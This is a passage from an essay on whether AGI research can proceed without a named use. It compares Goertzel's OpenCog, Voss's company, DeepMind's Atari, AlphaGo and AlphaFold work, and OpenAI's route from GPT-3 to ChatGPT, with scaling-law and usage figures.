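The jump would be good evidence for synergy if it came, but Goertzel's post gave no date for it, so its absence could never count against his claim. A sponsor needs something to check before the jump.

One possibility is to look for the synergy itself. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) defines it as a relationship between processes that can help each other when they get stuck. Its central condition is roughly that passing a problem to another process and bringing back the answer takes less work than carrying on alone. Engineers could test this with only two components. They could collect problems on which a reasoning program gets stuck, let a learning program help with half of them, and give the reasoning program extra computer time for the other half. If the help solved no more problems than the extra time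 did, there would be no synergy between those two components. If it solved many more, and the advantage grew as the team added a third component and a fourth, a sponsor would have a reason to continue long before the machine could make coffee.

This would not settle everything, because two components may work well together in a design that lacks an essential third, and Laird and Wray's warning would still apply. Goertzel also told the anonymous commenter that measures of a system's internals convince only people who already have some confidence in the approach. But the second team in the toy calculation would find it harder to hide a lack of progress, because an inspector could ask why the tenth component had not improved in five years.

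Under the same post, Josh Jordan asked about the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs for compressing text. Goertzel answered that programmers could make small gains by adjusting existing methods, that large gains would be extremely hard, and that there might be no feasible progress in between. Language models predict text, and a program that predicts text better can also compress it further, so their steady, measurable gains from scaling are the sort of intermediate progress he doubted.

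The anonymous commenter had said that the difficulty of measuring progress might belong to OpenCog's approach and not to AGI in general, and language models support this. Goertzel can still reply that language models are not progress toward AGI. In the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), he says that serious AGI researchers understand that scaling them will not produce full human-level AGI. He may be right, but a funder choosing between two uncertain approaches will naturally prefer the one whose progress can be measured.

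Surprise tests have also become practical. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, a program has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that let it keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. Still, the test is close to the examination that Goertzel described in 2011, and the builders of a synergetic design could enter their own system.

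### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog's central component is a store of knowledge called the Atomspace. It is a network whose links can join more than two items and can carry labels and numbers. For example, a link might record a 0.9 probability that a cup will break if it falls. Programs for different kinds of thinking all work on this network, so each can use what the others have found.

Goertzel distinguishes several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, skills, experiences and goals. Each has its own way of learning, which faces its own combinatorial explosion. Goertzel hopes that these ways of learning will help one another avoid the worst of the explosions. Suppose the reasoning program is trying to open a locked box and has thousands of plans to consider. A memory of someone putting a key in a drawer would let it discard nearly all of them. Lighthill had argued that people would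 always have to supply such shortcuts, one subject at a time. In OpenCog, other parts of the machine would supply them, which is a good answer to Lighthill in principle.

In practice the work went slowly. Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *From here to AGI*, conceded that complex architectures of this kind were still "partially implemented and inadequately tested". They planned to use one architecture to develop early applications in six areas at once: characters in video games, mobile robots, genomics, conversation, theorem proving, and programs that learn to write programs. They considered this variety critical because it would keep the system general throughout its development. The variety also addresses Voss's fear that an application will take over the project, since six applications are unlikely to favor the same design choices. But if synergy is tricky, the unfinished system would perform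 worse than a specialized program in all six areas.

Goertzel and Yu thought their plan could be complete in a decade or less, which meant by 2024, but acknowledged that such estimates are hard to make. In 2018 Goertzel described the full design, by then called PrimeAGI, as still under construction on top of OpenCog. The project had produced the Atomspace, several programs that worked with it and a good deal of theory.

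OpenCog's successor is called Hyperon. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recorded debate with Goertzel, Shapira links to Hyperon as a framework for AGI, alongside a project called OmegaClaw, and gives Goertzel's date for AGI as 2029. Hyperon also has a small place in the academic field, where the AGI Society offered a Hyperon Prize of $250 for the best student paper at its 2026 conference. In the same announcement, Goertzel says that AGI still needs further research advances, so by his own account the project has not yet reached the critical level of completeness. Sceptics can at least check the 2029 date, but the forecast covers AGI from any source, and if another company got there first with a different design, that would not help confirm cognitive synergy.

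### Voss's company and the missing starting line

Peter Voss also believed that general intelligence comes from components working together, but he planned to have a complete machine much sooner. His company, Adaptive A.I., would build the memory first, then the individual abilities, then a simple version of all of them working together, before making the machine more intelligent. Voss reduced the computing power the early versions needed by using coarse data, and the prototype ran on a single ordinary 2002 PC with 512 megabytes of memory. He expected this crude system to be highly competitive in applications that needed a system to adapt by itself, whereas it would be useless if abilities simply multiplied.

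Voss aimed for roughly animal-level abilities and called robotics, language and formal logic a "costly sideshow" at that stage. Like Brooks, he argued from the timetable of evolution that the step from animals to people was small, and the same doubts apply to his argument. Language, which he wanted to postpone, turned out to be a very productive starting point.

Voss kept commercial work on a separate track within the same company, whereas Goertzel used separate organisations. A draft of the roadmap by Adams and colleagues lists Goertzel as leader of OpenCog, chief scientist of a financial prediction firm, and chairman of an AI consultancy and a bioinformatics firm. Both arrangements protected the general design from customers, but they also left the research without demanding users like DARPA's naval officers at Pearl Harbor.

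By 2017 some engineers sympathetic to AGI thought that the field had not really begun. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, offered four observations in support of this:

1. Nobody had a mathematical description of what AGI should have, such as creativity, flexibility or autonomy.
2. AGI research was a niche outside mainstream AI.
3. Most mainstream researchers did not claim that their systems understood things as people do.
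4. The gap between existing methods and AGI was too big for ordinary step-by-step research to cross.

The second and third describe what researchers were doing and saying, and a field can be unfashionable and still have a good place to start. The first is true, but engineers have often built things before anyone could define them properly. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth. Alpcan and colleagues held that incremental work in mainstream AI could not wear down "the mountain of AGI" until somebody found a good starting point, after which incremental progress would begin. They proposed looking for one in control theory, which treats a machine and its surroundings as a single system, and in combining neural networks with symbols that people can read.

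They also concluded that there was "no need to panic" about progress towards AGI. It is risky to infer this from the lack of an agreed starting point. Mainstream researchers kept improving the statistical methods that Alpcan and colleagues had judged too far from the goal, and within a few years those methods had produced language models that could write, program and pass examinations. Developers built these models without waiting for the field to agree on a starting point, and people still disagree about whether the models are the beginning of AGI.

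## DeepMind begins with games

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. They chose a much smaller first project, a program that would learn to play early Atari video games. The roadmap group had treated video games as one scenario among several in 2009, but DeepMind committed to them. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that the founders might have been 20 years too early, and that the only way to find out was to try.

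### What the founders told investors

Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter article that retells part of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes DeepMind as a company with no plan for a product. Hassabis wanted to "solve intelligence" by combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One early investor, David Gammon, asked the founders to explain this to his wife, an artist, and his three sons, and the family voted unanimously to invest. DeepMind could raise money without naming a use, but only on very poor terms. In December 2010 Peter Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of the company.

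Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so this is partly Hassabis's own view of his motives. An early version of DeepMind's website said that its first commercial applications would be in mobile social gaming, according to CNN Money's *Google buys artificial intelligence* (2014). By January 2014 the site listed them as "simulations, e-commerce and games", without details, according to Collins's *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million* (2014). Neither version named a task or a customer, so nobody could have judged the company by them. International Business Times reported that DeepMind had no commercial products when Google bought it.

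By 2013 Hassabis was trying to raise another $65 million, and the Atari program was the main selling point. Many of the investors had grown up with the games. Founders Fund then broke a promise to invest $10 million, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, Thiel had liked the company in 2010 partly because so few people believed in it, but by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream.

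Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. Google's co-founder Larry Page had told Hassabis that he could spend his career trying to build something like Google, or use Google's resources to build AGI. Not long afterwards, DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff. Google's funding let Hassabis work for several years without the customers that Voss had feared.

### Why games

DeepMind could use an existing testing ground. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented free software that let a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a console released in 1977. They called success across these games an "achievable stepping stone" towards general competence.

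The games have several advantages for this purpose. Each one keeps a score, which the software turns into a reward, so nobody has to decide whether the program played well. All of them use the same screen and the same 18 joystick actions, so researchers can move a program to a new game without rebuilding it. Researchers can also repeat games quickly, because the software could get through a million frames in under three minutes, compared with more than four and a half hours at normal speed.

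More than 500 games exist, and they vary in difficulty. A player scores often in *Pong*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores an underground maze, and Bellemare and colleagues thought this would take far more planning than existing general methods could manage. Other people designed the games to entertain human players, so AI researchers could not have shaped them to suit their methods.

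To prevent cheating, Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that researchers should adjust their program on a few games and then test it, ideally only once, on games they had not used. One of their own methods, designed to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the practice games and much worse on the new ones.

A game score can partly replace a use case. It lets outsiders compare programs and gives a sponsor something to check long before anyone has an AGI. DARPA's land vehicle lacked such a measure, because its engineers could prepare for one road and one demonstration. But most work has no score and can't be started over.

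### How the Atari program learned

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The program started with no information about any particular game beyond the available actions.

1. **Look at the screen.** The program shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four pictures together. A single picture would not show which way a ball was moving.
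2. **Value each action.** A neural network takes these pixels and produces one number for each available action. The number estimates how many points the player will collect from then on after taking that action, with later points counting for less.
3. **Act.** The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Sometimes it acts at random, in case it has missed something better. At first it always acts at random, and over the first million frames this falls to one time in ten.
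4. **Remember.** It stores what it saw, what it did, what it scored and what it saw next, and keeps about a million of the most recent frames.
5. **Learn.** It draws 32 of these memories at random and adjusts the network so that its estimates fit them better.

The last step needs a target for the estimates, and nobody tells the program the right answer. It makes its own target from the reward *r* that it received and its estimate for the next screen *s*′:

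*y* = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *Q* is the network's estimate, the maximum is over the possible next actions *a*′, and *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose the ball in Breakout is coming down and the network gives "move left" a value of 5. The program moves left and scores nothing, but on the next screen its best action has a value of 8. If *γ* is 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so training raises the estimate from 5 towards 7.2. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the moments when the program scores to the moves that made scoring possible.

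The random memories matter because successive screens are nearly identical. A program that learned only from what had just happened might start moving left, see mostly the left side of the screen, and learn about little else. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that switching the memory off made the program much worse.

### The results of 2013 and 2015

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues tested the program on seven games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them, and on three it beat a human expert who had practised each game for about two hours. The percentages below use the scale DeepMind adopted in 2015, on which random play is 0 and the human is 100.

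| Game | Human expert | DQN average | DQN on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The program did worst in games that require long-term planning. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine must collect swimmers and surface before its air runs out.

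Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for every game, with one small exception. The program normally processed every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders it processed every third, because the timing of the lasers' blinking made them invisible at the usual interval.

The 2015 version played 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them and exceeded 75 per cent of a professional player's level on more than half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and break bricks. A few games took longer, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, dates success across 57 games to 2020.

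DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so a network that had mastered Pong could not play Breakout. But to switch games, engineers only had to run the training again, whereas they would have had to reprogram Deep Blue. The learning method was fairly general even though each trained network was narrow.

That gave DeepMind some reason to expect its first system to extend further, although it had tried the system only on Atari games. "Games are just our training domain," Hassabis told Martin Ford in an interview published by Packt. Kumaran and Hassabis suggested that similar technology might one day plan a backpacking trip through Europe or help with discoveries in climate science, medicine and genomics. As with the uses on the old website, they gave no dates or customers.

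### From Atari to AlphaZero

The Atari program chose its actions without looking ahead. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier tried programs that looked ahead by testing moves in a copy of the game. These beat the learning programs of the time on most of the games, but took about 15 seconds to choose each action. Looking ahead runs into the same combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described, because with 18 actions and 60 frames a second, there are about 10⁷⁵ ways to play a single second.

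DeepMind's next famous program, AlphaGo, combined learning with looking ahead. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes the method in three parts. AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reinforced whatever led to wins. During a match, it searched only the most promising lines of play. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions.

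A later version learned without any human games, and its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. Given only the rules of chess, AlphaZero learned within hours to beat the best specialised programs of the day. It had found its own heuristics in three different games, contrary to Lighthill's expectations, and its generality had not made it weaker than specialised programs.

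AlphaGo took its use of deep networks with reinforcement learning, and some of its staff, from the Atari work. David Silver, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, played a large part in AlphaGo (Fortune, *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup*, 2026). But AlphaGo's search was new, and AlphaZero had to be given the rules of each game, unlike the Atari program.

### Cooling Google's data centres

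In 2016 DeepMind could finally point to a use for its work that had a customer and a measurable result. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported a test in a working data centre that cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. Overhead, which is all the energy that does not reach the computers, fell by 15 per cent. A building that had used 20 units of overhead for every 100 that reached its computers would now use 17. InfoQ (2016) cited an early report that such savings might eventually repay some or all of what Google had paid for DeepMind.

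However, the system predicted how efficiently the data centre would run and did not play games. Engineers trained its neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure an hour ahead, to check that the recommended settings were safe. Google had begun applying machine learning to its data centres two years earlier, and DeepMind's researchers had joined the work only in the previous few months. The savings show that Google gained some capable engineers when it bought DeepMind, but are weak evidence that learning to play Breakout leads to useful products.

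At first the system only made recommendations to the data centre's managers. In 2018 Google gave it direct control of cooling at several sites (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). Its savings rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months, according to a news report carried by MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*.

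*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that the controller used it. It does count later experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that those experiments saved about 9 per cent of the energy at a university's cooling plant and 13 per cent at a commercial building. These savings were useful but less spectacular.

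### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is DeepMind's best-known benefit to the public. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read a chain's sequence fairly easily, but finding its shape could take years of laboratory work. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes well enough that Hassabis considers the 50-year-old problem solved. DeepMind has since published predictions for about 200 million proteins, more than 3 million researchers have used them, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

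AlphaFold is a poor example for advocates of general research, because it had everything that critics of AGI ask for. Its task was to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and its users were biologists. It also had an independent test in a contest called CASP. Since 1994 the organisers have given competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind could have given good answers to every question in Heilmeier's Catechism.

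AlphaFold took little of its method from the game programs. It learned mainly from protein shapes that biologists had already measured, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself. Hassabis writes that AlphaGo's success in a huge space of possible moves suggested that AI could handle the complexity of nature. This explains his confidence but does not identify a technique that the protein team reused. He calls AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, AlphaGo's most direct descendant.

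The evidence from staffing is mixed. Hassabis led the project, and people who had spent years training large neural networks were nearby. But Jumper had worked on proteins before joining DeepMind, and a biology laboratory could also have hired him.

AlphaFold most clearly depended on Google's money. Google funded a large laboratory that did not have to sell anything, so it could keep a strong team on proteins for several years. University groups had worked on the problem for decades without such resources. A government with no interest in AGI could in principle have funded the same team, but none did. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence for the value of generous funding and a well-chosen problem. It is much weaker evidence that a general design produces uses by itself, and Hassabis calls the company's scientific models "highly specialized".

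### The general systems of 2026

DeepMind's main general system is now Gemini, a family of models that handle text, images, sound, video and computer code. Gemini comes mainly from language modelling. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of existing material, using a network design that Google researchers outside DeepMind invented in 2017. No version of the Atari program could have become Gemini just by playing more games.

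The work on games contributed more to what happens after that first stage. Hassabis says the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to reason, though he does not say how much of their ability comes from these. The connection is clearer in AlphaProof, which combines language models with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning. Together with a companion program for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics suits the method because a computer can check a formal proof, so the program's attempts can be scored. In 2025 a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard with an approach Hassabis describes as inspired by AlphaGo.

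Games were therefore a partly successful starting point. DeepMind went step by step from Atari to programs that taught themselves chess and helped to prove theorems, which is further than Brooks got with his insect-like robots. But the broad knowledge that lets Gemini discuss almost any subject came from text. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis was sure that large models of this kind would be a key component of AGI. His only doubt was whether they would be the whole of it.

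DeepMind still trains programs to play games, but its current game player, SIMA 2, is built on Gemini. Silver left in January 2026 to start his own company. DeepMind is also much less free to work apart from products. For years it worked separately within Google, but Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* reports that competition over AI has given it a central role in the company's products. Google has also reorganised its leadership to turn research into products faster.

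## OpenAI from research without a product to ChatGPT

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do so first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. That December Altman, Musk and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. It released ChatGPT seven years later.

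OpenAI is now the obvious example for anyone who thinks that work on AGI can begin without a use in mind. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman remembers a research lab with no product, no business model and not even a sketch of an idea. He slightly understates how much direction the lab had, since OpenAI published a list of goals, signed by Altman, about six months after it opened.

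### Robots, games and language

In its opening announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The announcement named no product or first system. Greg Brockman wrote it with Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with no interim product. They recalled that researchers had once expected tasks such as chess to lead them to human-level intelligence, but the solutions had turned out much less general than people had hoped. They preferred deep learning, in which engineers design one kind of network and let the data fit it to different problems. Donors committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

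The list of June 2016 was more definite. OpenAI (2016) wanted a measure of how well a single agent could do what its user wanted across games, robotics and language tasks. It also set up three projects:

- an ordinary shop-bought robot that does basic housework
- an agent that carries out a complex task described in words, and asks questions if the description is ambiguous
- a single agent that learns to play a wide variety of games

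The three projects were candidates for a starting point because OpenAI hoped each would produce learning methods it could use elsewhere. Like Turing in 1950, it preferred to try several rather than choose one. The robot also had a use, since many households would like help with the dishes, but OpenAI gave no date and no test the robot had to pass.

OpenAI dropped the robot and changed the games project. Its researchers trained a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, but by 2021 the company had disbanded the robotics team without producing anything that could do housework. The games project concentrated on one game, Dota 2. Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy director, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that its systems could beat human champions. This was impressive, but a system that plays only Dota 2 is what OpenAI had set out to avoid in its 2016 list. The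 language project became ChatGPT. OpenAI had chosen a good goal there without knowing how to reach it, having written in 2016 that no promising algorithms existed for carrying on a conversation or following complex instructions.

OpenAI's April 2018 charter returned to general terms. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promised to try to build it directly. Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition covers thousands of uses and does not specify a first one. When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise more money, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *The OpenAI Mission* that nobody could be much more specific, because describing the effects of AGI was as hard as describing those of computers in 1900 or the internet in 1950. Their one example was a network of computerised doctors that pools more clinical experience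 than any person could have.

That spring a journalist asked Altman on stage how OpenAI would make money. He said they had no idea, but that OpenAI had told investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, Altman said they were welcome to laugh, but he believed it.

Altman's answer makes some sense, because a machine that outperforms people at most paid work ought to be able to write a business plan. But nobody can check the promise until the machine exists, so it gave investors no way to judge OpenAI in the meantime. Merchant, a technology journalist who discusses the remark in a report for the AI Now Institute, accepts that Altman meant it. He suggests that investors tolerated it because years of low interest rates had made them used to companies such as Uber and WeWork, which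 lost money and promised enormous growth. On this view, AGI was partly a story for attracting money and staff. If Merchant is right, OpenAI's success at raising money in 2019 is no guide to how promising its research was.

### Why text worked

In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman says that while most of OpenAI worked on games and the robot hand, one researcher became excited about language models, and a team gradually formed. He adds that in 2016 such models were still a very distant idea.

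*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and gives a probability to every possible next word. (The model actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Engineers train it by collecting an enormous amount of text and adjusting the model to give more probability to the word that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. The task is broad, because a model that predicts the next word well has to be able to complete sums such as "17 + 26 =", recipes, French translations and legal contracts.

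Engineers measure the errors with a quantity called the loss. For a text of *n* words, in which the model gave the correct words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3. Engineers calculate the loss on text they kept out of training, so the model can't do well just by memorising.

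In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, working with OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls very regularly as models get bigger. When they increased the computing used for training, and chose the size of the model sensibly, the loss was roughly proportional to the computing raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. For an imaginary model that starts with a loss of 3, the rule gives these results:

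| Computing used | Loss | Typical probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 1 in 14 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 1 in 8 |

Later researchers revised the details, but the regularity held well enough to plan by. OpenAI could train several small, cheap models, draw a line through their losses, and estimate what a large one would achieve before paying for it. This closely resembles the midterm exam in Heilmeier's Catechism. It also gave OpenAI a measure that improved a little with each improvement in the system, something Goertzel and Wigmore thought AGI projects might have to do without. If the method had stopped working, OpenAI would have seen the line flatten.

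OpenAI had working models for years before it had a use for them, and each was a simpler version of the next. From 2018 to 2020, its models grew from 117 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, while the training task stayed essentially the same.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so nobody could tell from a loss of 2.38 whether a model would write good advertisements. A steady fall in the loss also doesn't prove that this line of work leads to AGI, and Goertzel still thinks it doesn't. The table also shows why OpenAI could not remain a laboratory without customers. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and reduces the loss by less. Altman says that after GPT-3 the company was heading for models that cost a billion dollars, which is hard to pay for as pure science "unless you're like a particle accelerator".

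### Looking for a use

By 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, a model that its staff found impressive but did not know what to do with. It had already released the model's predecessor, GPT-2, for anyone to download, and not much had happened. In June 2020 it opened GPT-3 to outside programmers through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. A customer sent in text and the model continued it. A shopkeeper could paste in three product descriptions and the name of a fourth product, and GPT-3 would probably write the missing description. Altman told the audience at Sequoia that OpenAI released the API because it "couldn't figure out what to build" and hoped that somebody else would.

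The only real businesses Altman remembers using OpenAI's API in the GPT-3 period were a few companies that sold copywriting, the writing of advertisements and other sales text. By GPT-3.5, he thinks about eight kinds of business could make money using the API.

OpenAI's own researchers noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description in English, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that. They trained a version further on public code and named it Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and colleagues gave both models 164 small programming problems that a computer could mark automatically. With one attempt at each, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved 28.8 per cent. Codex went into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. A general model had suggested this use to OpenAI, but OpenAI turned it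 into a product by choosing a specific task, users and a test, as critics of AGI recommend.

The other discovery came from the Playground, a web page where programmers could try out GPT-3 before building anything with it. Many of them just kept talking to it, even though it was terrible at conversation. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers got better at a second stage of training, in which people compare the model's answers, another model learns to grade answers as those people would, and the language model is trained further to earn high grades. This made it much more pleasant to talk to.

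Altman's two 2025 interviews differ slightly on how much of this surprised OpenAI. At Sequoia, he made it sound as if users had revealed the idea of a chatbot. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had talked about building one even before the API but had thought the model wasn't good enough. The 2016 list supports the Stratechery account. OpenAI already had the idea, and Playground users showed that people wanted a conversation partner, even a bad one.

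Even then, most of the staff expected little. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and planned to release a chatbot based on it, and GPT-3.5 seemed poor by comparison. Altman wanted to release the chat interface earlier, with GPT-3.5, partly because he feared that introducing the interface and GPT-4 together would overwhelm the public. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", under a name chosen within about a day. More than a million people had registered by 5 December. Fortune found that in the first 24 hours a dermatologist asked it medical questions, a marketer had it write instructions for an image generator, and many students gave it their homework.

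Voss had feared that customers would divert a project like this. Customers did change OpenAI. Altman says that he had wanted to run an AGI lab and did not expect to run a big consumer internet company. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that by 2024 the mission in OpenAI's tax filings had been cut to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety. But customers did not push OpenAI into building something narrow, because the product they were paying for was, unusually, a general model that could do a bit of everything.

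### What people do with it

Chatterji and colleagues published the first large study of what all these people were doing. All the authors worked at OpenAI except David Deming, an economist at Harvard. They took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, picked one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic so that no person read them. They left out business accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, people who had not logged in, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. (OpenAI's own summary, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives a total of 1.5 million conversations, but the shares by topic come from the smaller sample.)

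| Purpose | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

Practical guidance includes fitness plans, how-to advice and tutoring, which accounted for about a tenth of all messages over the whole period. About two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to existing text. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 per cent. In June 2024 nearly half of all messages concerned paid work. A year later the figure was 27 per cent, although the number of work messages had more than tripled.

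The figure for programming is low partly because many programmers use these models through the API or coding tools, which the study did not cover. Share of messages is also a poor measure of value, since one question about a drug interaction may matter more than fifty about birthday poems. OpenAI drew up the categories by looking at what people were already doing, and they are not use cases in the strict sense. "Practical guidance", for example, doesn't specify a user or a standard of success, and a manager could not have built a product from it in 2015.

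By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Media had become the fastest-growing purpose after a new image generator came out in April, reaching 7.8 per cent of messages worldwide and more than 10 per cent in Brazil and Colombia. At work, people were more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, still covers only personal accounts, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

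Individual users also seem to find new uses over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that after six months people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. This count is cumulative and can only go up, so the increase is less striking than it sounds. But the same people were also sending 50 per cent more messages a day, a measure that could have fallen.

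The newest models can do work that appears on none of OpenAI's early lists. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent. The index is a small version of Nilsson's employment test, limited to work that people can do on a computer.

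Mathematical research is even further from copywriting. If a company wants to connect a thousand villages by cable and knows the price of every possible link, the cheapest set of links that joins them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had looked for decades for a method that always finds this set without making random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one on 23 November 2026. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month, they wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas entirely, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. AI companies now deliberately train their models on mathematics, but OpenAI did not have to list spanning trees as a use in 2015 to end up with a model that could solve this problem.

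### How much one success proves

We are discussing OpenAI because it succeeded. If thirty laboratories each spent $50 million trying to build AGI with no use in mind, and one produced ChatGPT, the approach would have worked once in thirty times. People who heard only about that one would think the approach works. Nobody has a complete list of the real attempts, but it would include Brooks's humanoid, OpenCog and Voss's company.

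Altman's advice to other founders has the same flaw. He told the Sequoia audience that he had never seen people succeed massively by working backwards from a grand plan, and that he prefers to do whatever is in front of him. To know whether he is right, we would also have to count the people who worked that way and failed.

The example is still useful. A single success refutes the claim that such research can't lead to anything useful until somebody names the use. It may also be enough for an investor. If the winning laboratory is worth $10 billion, an investor who spent $1.5 billion backing all thirty has done extremely well. A research council that could afford only one of them would probably have lost its money. OpenAI's success therefore gives a much better reason to funders who can back many projects than to those who must choose one.

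OpenAI itself made a few bets, on robots, games and language, and could give up the first two without closing. If Musk and Altman had instead founded a household robot company in 2015, with a clear use and a clear customer, it would very likely have failed.

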